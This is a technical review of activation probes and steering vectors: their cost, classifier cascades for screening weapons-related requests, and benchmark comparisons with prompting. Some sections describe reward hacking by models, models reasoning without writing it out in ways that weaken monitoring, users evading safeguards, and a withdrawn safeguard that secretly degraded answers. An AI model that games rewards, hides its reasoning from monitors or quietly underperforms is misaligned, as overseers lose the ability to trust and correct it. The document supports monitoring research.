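Fitting an attention probe on long inputs largely solved the problem without a new design, but it cost 22 times as much as fitting on short ones. The main difficulty is storing the hidden states. If each has 4,096 two-byte entries, as in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's states for a million-token input take up about 8 gigabytes. A few hundred such inputs won't fit in the memory of the processors that do the fitting, so the data has to move in and out continually. Developers incur this cost every time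 they refit the probe, whereas they have to find a better pooling rule only once.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The usual remedy for too many false alarms is a cascade, in which a cheap detector handles the clear cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe score s:

- if s ≤ t₀, treat the request as harmless;
- if t₀ < s < t₁, ask a language model;
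- if s ≥ t₁, treat the request as harmful.

The two thresholds can be at different distances from the probe's original threshold, because errors on one side are more serious than errors on the other. To find good pairs, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every request to the language model. They then return requests to the probe from the top and bottom of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per language model call avoided.

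A probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The cascade of the rolling-means probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending requests to Flash at random could not achieve this. If Flash handled a random 8% of requests, the error would be about 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash's 2.04%. The cascade has a lower error because it uses Flash where the probe's score is inconclusive and keeps the probe's classification on some requests that Flash would get wrong.

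The exact saving is less clear. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, while a fiftieth of the cost would imply 2% if every request cost the same. The researchers also traced the trade-off between cost and error on the test data, and the confidence intervals of most settings overlap. There is good evidence that a cascade is much cheaper than using Flash for everything, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost level.

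### Anthropic's probe for replies in progress

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted Anthropic's probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the model's reply as well as the user's request, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

At each token t, the probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and computes a logit z_t = w·ψ_t + b. During fitting, the researchers average this logit over the last 16 tokens:

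z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})/16

Averaging the logits over 16 tokens stops a single odd token from triggering a refusal. If one token has a logit of 12 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −2, the average is about −1.1, which is still on the harmless side of zero.

The labels cause a further problem, because each one applies to a whole exchange, not to a token. A harmful exchange often opens with harmless text, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

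L = Σ r_t ℓ(y, z̄_t), where r_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

ℓ is the logistic loss for an exchange with label y, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has four scored positions, with smoothed logits of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The last position gets 98% of the weight.

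| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

If the exchange is harmful, a probe whose score stays low and then rises has worked correctly, and the new loss is small. If the exchange is harmless, one confident false alarm produces a large loss, which suits a system where a single flag ends the reply. The ordinary loss penalises the correct probe in the first case four times as much as the false alarm in the second.

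Smoothing and weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best. Using all layers also worked better than using fewer. In use, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens. Pooling therefore differs between fitting and use. Such a mismatch lowered AUROC in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe with the running average, so their results already include any loss.

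For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

### Combining the probe with a second classifier

In Anthropic's production system, the probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, evaluates the text of the exchange. The final logit combines the two:

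z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The second classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, though both still count. If the probe gives an exchange 1 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is −0.35, and the exchange is classified as harmless if the final threshold is zero. Two text classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, but the probe's ranking of exchanges agreed less with the classifier's. In offline tests, the probe and classifier together detected harmful exchanges better than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute.

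Cunningham and colleagues had already built a two-stage cascade without a probe, and the figures for the two systems are easy to confuse. The table gives compute use relative to Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

| System | Probe | Relative cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for input and output | No | 100% | 0.073% |
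| One classifier for the whole exchange | No | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | No | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Yes | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The eightfold saving from adding the probe comes from using less compute for screening and sending less traffic to the second stage. Without the probe, a text classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage screened everything and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of 0.055. On live traffic, this is a saving of about eighteenfold relative to running the second stage on everything. In offline tests on a set of weapons-related exchanges, a similar cascade had achieved a hundredfold saving by the same comparison.

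The refusal rate was higher with the probe than without it, at 0.050% of requests rather than 0.036%. The paper's summary compares the 0.050% with the 0.38% of a system from 2025, which makes the change look like a large improvement. The probe may not have caused the difference between 0.036% and 0.050%, because the two systems protected different models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the second classifier's role also changed. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

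Anthropic paid testers to try to evade its production system, and they found fewer serious failures per attempt than in its predecessors. Google DeepMind reports that determined users can still get past all its detectors.

### Figures that only the developer can check

Anthropic's live figures come from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. They show how much traffic the probe passed on and how much the whole system would have refused, but not how many of those refusals were correct. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the refused requests could be mostly harmless biology questions or mostly real attempts to build weapons.

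Figures from live traffic also don't show what share of harmful requests a system misses. Estimating that share would require labeling a sample of the requests the system didn't flag. If one in 100,000 of those were harmful, a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about one. Developers therefore measure misses on collections of known harmful requests, which may not resemble the ones that get through.

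Outsiders can't rerun either study because the models, traffic and harmful examples are private. Google DeepMind repeated its comparison of designs on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, with public data, but that can't confirm the error rates of the Gemini probes. Companies also have much more reason to describe a monitor that worked than one they withdrew, so two reports of success are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

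### Monitoring agents for reward hacking

Probes could also detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, it may copy a remembered solution after being told to work the problem out. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

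The company took the mean difference between simple invented code examples and used it as a direction to look for reward hacking in real work. To check what the direction represents, the company searched web text for the passages that activate it most. These included one about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and another about a program that hid information in an image to cheat. The passages make it plausible that the direction tracks gaming a measure, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "know" in the title, because a direction can accompany cheating without the model being aware of it.

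Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks for agents. It reports that its probes generalise well beyond their fitting data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reviews the written reasoning. Rates this high make a detector look better than it would where reward hacking is rare and most flags could be false alarms, as in the example with the Gemini probes. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and find faulty tasks, but does not report having done so.

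Anthropic gives a different reason for wanting such monitors. Its interpretability team warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, that reading a model's output and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. The argument supports building such monitors but doesn't show that they work.

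### The recurring work

The cost per token is so low that most of the expense of a deployed probe lies elsewhere, in work that the developer has to repeat:

- Someone has to supply labels. Google DeepMind used cybersecurity experts. Anthropic generated its exchanges with language models and took the probe's labels from a larger classifier, which is cheaper but can pass that classifier's mistakes on to the probe.
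- Thresholds need checking against live traffic. Anthropic set its single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it then refused 0.038% of real traffic. That was a text classifier, but a probe's threshold has the same problem.
- A new model needs a new fit, or at least a new test. Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and had to use activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to protect that model. A text classifier can move to a new model more easily because it doesn't depend on hidden states.
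- The serving software has to expose the hidden states, and fitting has to store or recompute them. Google DeepMind saves them to disk, which is practical for one layer. Anthropic uses every layer, which in the 46-layer example would take 377 kilobytes per token instead of 8, and finds it faster to run the model again during fitting.
- The whole path from request to refusal needs testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could make a good classifier useless, and even a correct probe's verdicts can change with the batch size.
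- Something has to happen after a flag. The system can refuse, stop the reply, consult a second classifier or pass the request to another model.

Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity and biology pass flagged requests to a less capable Opus model. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes another round of adjustment in September. The updated safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable at cyberattacks. Neither system card identifies these classifiers as probes, but a probe used the same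 way would need the same upkeep.

### Steering in deployed products

None of these reports describes a deployed product that sets a steering strength for each item, though unpublished systems or steering tools sold by smaller companies may do so.

The closest case is an early safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic meant to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. The bloggers thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and Willison (2026) quote the original system card, which listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. Anthropic would not have told users when the safeguard was active, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

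Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected to a tool that could secretly do worse work than the user had asked for. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. According to the system card's list of changes for 11 June, the replacement passes such requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do. The passage that thezvi and Willison quote gives no steering strengths and doesn't make clear whether Anthropic ever used steering vectors for this purpose on live traffic. Selecting 0.03% of requests would have been a form of gating, but doesn't by itself imply that the strength differed for each selected request.

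Anthropic does steer models in its own tests. The same system card has sections on steering Claude Mythos 5 to reduce its awareness of being graded, and on suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated. Researchers running a test can compare steered and unsteered behaviour and discard a run that goes wrong, but a user of a steered product sees only the steered reply.

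## Comparisons with prompting and with directions that need no new fitting

Keeping a probe or steering vector up to date is only worth the trouble if nothing easier does the same job. The obvious alternative is to ask for the change in the prompt, which takes no labelled examples and usually carries over to a new model. Another is to reuse something that already exists, such as a single neuron or a vector fitted for another purpose.

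Researchers can easily skew these comparisons by accident. If they test a steering vector at eleven strengths and report the best result, but test only one prompt, steering has had more chances to do well.

### Steering and prompting for summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models summarise chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity of the summaries with steering vectors and with prompts. The steering vectors were mean differences, fitted on 100 contrasting examples per property. The prompts added an instruction, such as to use simple language or emphasise optimistic viewpoints.

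These are average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles. A lower reading difficulty means simpler text, which was the aim here.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic focus | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
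| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, steering did about as well as the prompt. (The paper says steering matched or exceeded the prompt on sentiment, but steering scored 0.20 and the prompt scored 0.27.) At a strength of 2, steering moved topic and sentiment much further but simplified the text less than at 1. The spread of the difficulty scores also doubled, so some of these summaries were probably degraded.

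The abstract's claim that prompting gives weaker control held mainly for small models. In larger ones, prompting and steering were on par. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, whereas steering strengths above 2 damaged it badly. The models first invented facts to suit the target, such as good news that was not in the article, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words.

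Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move average sentiment to 0.5, while steering with an encouraging prompt needed a strength of only 0.5. The benefit depends on lowering the strength. In one Qwen model steered towards a topic at strengths above 1, the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone did at the same strength.

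The comparison favoured steering, which was tuned more than prompting. Braun and colleagues tried 11 steering strengths but only a few hand-written prompts, though they didn't search for the best layer. A better-worded prompt might have reversed steering's win in the smaller models, so that result is less convincing than prompting's draw with steering in the larger ones.

They also tested a gate that skips any token whose hidden state already lies further towards the target than the average positive example. The gate reduced the damage but also weakened the control. A lower fixed strength would do the same, and the gate was compared only with a fixed strength of 1, so the test doesn't show that gating helped.

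### AxBench

The best-known evidence for prompting comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 500 concepts, taken from sparse autoencoder features, which a method has to bring into a model's replies to ordinary instructions. A language model judges each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), fluency (f) and relevance to the instruction (r). The score is their harmonic mean:

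3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/r)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Strong steering that earns 2, 1 and 0.5 gets an overall score of 0.86, while mild steering that earns 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, so over-steering lowers the overall score substantially.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the original scores for two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
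|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored more than three times as high as the mean difference in both models. Later methods have closed most of this gap. One of them, HyperSteer, uses a second network to generate the intervention from an instruction. It scored 0.742 and 1.091 in the two models, just above prompting.

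Xenos and colleagues' method scored 0.36 to 0.47 higher than the mean difference on AxBench, but prompting still scored highest. They suggest that explicit instructions are especially good at controlling the topic of a reply. On truthfulness, personality and emotion, their method beat prompting in all three models they tested. Their best results used settings chosen separately for each concept, which favours the fitted method, so its loss on AxBench is stronger evidence than its wins elsewhere.

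*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It tries 20 strengths for each feature and keeps the one with the highest score, but it scores prompting, which has no strength to choose, by its plain average. Taking the highest of 20 noisy scores inflates the result unless the chosen strength is then scored again on new instructions. If all 20 strengths were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.1, the highest score would be 0.19 too high on average.

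Other criticisms concern what AxBench measures. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that its concepts are often very narrow and that its instructions are a random sample, not designed to test the concept. Yang and colleagues point out that it checks side effects only through fluency and instruction following. AxBench also seems likely to favour prompting, because each concept comes with a written label that can be used in a prompt. A behaviour that is hard to describe in a sentence would be a harder test for prompting.

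### How a prompt changes hidden states

Heyman and Vandeputte, of Nokia Bell Labs, ask what a prompt does inside the model that a steering vector does not. They take a reply written under an instruction such as "flatter the user" and run it through the model twice, once with the instruction and once without. The words of the reply are the same both times, so the difference between the hidden states at token i,

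Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction),

is the push that the instruction gave to that token. If prompting worked like fixed-strength steering, every Δᵢ would be the same vector.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to flatter pushed some tokens strongly and others barely at all. The pushes were strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards flattery or away from it. They were similarly uneven in other models and for other traits.

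A constant push can miss most of an instruction's effect when that effect varies across tokens. Suppose an instruction moves four successive tokens by 4, 0, 0 and 0 along one direction. The constant push with the smallest squared error is the average, 1. It leaves a squared error of 3² + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, compared with 16 for no push, so it reproduces only a quarter of the instruction's effect by this measure. In general, this share is the square of the average movement divided by the average of the squared movements, which equals 1 only if the instruction moves every token by the same amount.

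The imitating method, called prompt steering replacement, therefore computes a strength for each token from its hidden state:

push = a · max(0, w·h + b) · v

As before, a is an overall strength. Fitting adjusts w, b and v together so that the steered hidden states match those produced under the instruction as closely as possible, at the steered layer and all later ones. Another version maximises the probability of the prompted reply instead.

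DSAS scales its push by the probability of toxicity, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte fit w to the size of a push that worked. Their method also differs from MERA and In-Distribution Steering, which push each token towards a common level or limit. Heyman and Vandeputte say that prompts do not even out the tokens in this way.

### How much the per-token strength adds

The persona experiments steered three models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The table gives the average trait score, out of 100, at the overall strength that made each method's replies as coherent as the prompted ones.

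| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer, constant | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

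With one steered layer, varying the strength by token added 9 to 25 points. Training the vector to imitate the prompt, instead of taking a mean difference, added 14 to 29 points. Steering every layer added more than either change, 35 to 41 points over the one-layer version with constant strength. With every layer steered, varying the strength by token changed the results by only −3, +5 and +0.3 points.

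The hidden states suggest why. At layer 16, a constant push resembles the prompt's effect less than no steering does, but by layer 26 the later layers have reshaped it into an uneven pattern similar to the prompt's, so the model does some of the redistribution itself. A prompt's uneven pushes are therefore a good reason to try per-token strengths when steering a single layer, but they give little reason to expect much from per-token strengths when steering all layers.

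Tuning favoured steering here too, because Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the best overall steering strength but describe no comparable search over prompts. They also trained only on prompted replies that a judge had accepted as coherent and showing the trait, whereas the score for prompting includes replies that failed.

The test on formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections, was more even because it used a fixed overall strength of 1.

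| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token steering, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and per-token steering, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

These figures are the percentage of instructions followed, for vectors trained on the probability of the reply. Prompting did better than steering in three of the four models, partly because five kinds of instruction take an argument, and a vector for "use several sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. Without those five, steering did better in three models. Combining the two beat prompting alone in all four models, by 7 to 24 points, but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points.

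On AxBench, per-token steering at all layers scored 0.871 and 1.120, above prompting in both models, though relevance fell noticeably in the smaller one. The prompting scores are AxBench's own from 2025, and nobody had tried to improve the prompts since. Constant steering at all layers scored 0.783 and 1.053, so varying the strength added less than 0.1. In the 9-billion-parameter model with one steered layer, varying the strength gave no improvement (0.900, against 0.903 for constant steering).

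### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Prompt steering replacement needs a working prompt and hundreds of replies for every trait, while a model's own neurons need neither. Each neuron adds one of the weight columns that GPT-6 Astra edited in Qwen, scaled by an activation that varies by token. So a neuron is already a steering vector with a per-token strength, fitted when the model was trained.

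Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic Fellows Program, 23 November 2026) chose neurons in open models without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the choice, using the passages that activate each neuron most, written descriptions of it, and the words its vector makes the model more likely to produce. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

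An example from the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), suggests why neurons might be better at steering than at detection. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron has one clear effect as a steering vector, but if it were used to detect password cracking, it would flag questions about the Bible. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A fitted probe can combine thousands of coordinates to cancel false alarms like this one, but it needs labelled examples to learn which to cancel.

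The summary of the November results omits how steering strength was set for either method, so it's unclear whether "about as well" reflects equal tuning. The detection comparison was clearly unequal because only the classifiers had labels, and their advantage over the neurons shows how much labels help.

Choosing neurons by description also requires writing the descriptions first. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write them for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A safety detector has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar, which is much harder. One set of descriptions can serve many properties, so each new model needs a new set but each new behaviour does not.

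Another method builds a vector from a few words that express the target. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, did this by inverting the J-lens, a tool that translates hidden states into words the model is likely to say. The vectors worked well for making Qwen3-1.7B write in capital letters but were brittle for behaviours that a few words can't capture. The evidence comes from one blogger's experiments on one small model.

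### Persona vectors made for another purpose

Another way to avoid fitting a new direction is to take one from a published collection. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from a public library. Each vector is the difference between a model's average hidden state in the role and in its default manner, and all were made without sycophancy data. They compared these vectors with a mean-difference vector fitted on about 2,000 sycophantic and honest answers.

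The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states an opinion. "Gap" is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other answer, and "rate" is the percentage of agreeing answers. Both columns show changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: gap | Gemma 2 27B: rate | Qwen 3 32B: gap | Qwen 3 32B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted against sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
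| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues report that the three roles achieved 68% of the fitted vector's effect on the gap in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. When the effect is measured by the rate of agreeing answers, the figures are about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The roles' effect is comparable to the fitted vector's on either measure, but "98%" is too precise a description of the Qwen result. Random vectors also reduced the gap in Qwen by 0.76 on average, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

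The researchers tuned every vector by trying the same eight non-zero strengths on a separate half of the questions. Between 12% and 15% of the test questions had also appeared in the tuning half of another run. The role vectors therefore still needed labels to set their strength, though not their direction.

They also needed labels to choose the sign. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from them reduced it. The researchers left these two roles out of the averages. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy, so a role's name is a poor predictor of its vector's effect.

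Qwen still answered 16 simple factual questions correctly under Skeptic and Judge. This is reassuring, but it is a very small test of side effects. The experiment also does not include the simplest baseline, a system prompt telling the model to act as a sceptic.

### When fitting was worth the cost

Nothing in these studies supports fitting a plain mean difference for one layer when a prompt can describe the target. At best it matched prompting in the larger summarisation models, with more damage to the text, and on AxBench and the persona tests it did far worse. Fitting did pay off in some narrower circumstances:

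- **The model follows instructions poorly.** Steering's clearest advantage in the summaries was in small models, subject to the doubt about how good the prompts were.
- **A good prompt is already in place and falls short.** Adding a fitted vector raised instruction following in all four models, even without tuning the overall strength.
- **The task is detection and labels exist.** Trained classifiers usually beat neurons chosen by description, and a fitted probe still costs far less to run than a language model doing the same screening.
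- **A usable direction is available for nothing.** Labels are then better spent on the strength. Kelkar and colleagues needed them there, and ZhiW improved Astra's edit by training only the part that sets the strength at each token.

Compute is seldom the deciding factor. Suppose fitting a trait takes 2,000 sampled replies of 200 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens, and the vector replaces a 50-token instruction. Counting tokens alone, the vector saves as many as the fitting used after 8,000 requests, which a busy service handles in minutes. The saving is smaller on servers that process a shared instruction once and reuse the result. Labeling, testing different strengths and checking for side effects take more effort, and a developer may have to repeat them for the next model, whereas the instruction can be tried on that model unchanged.
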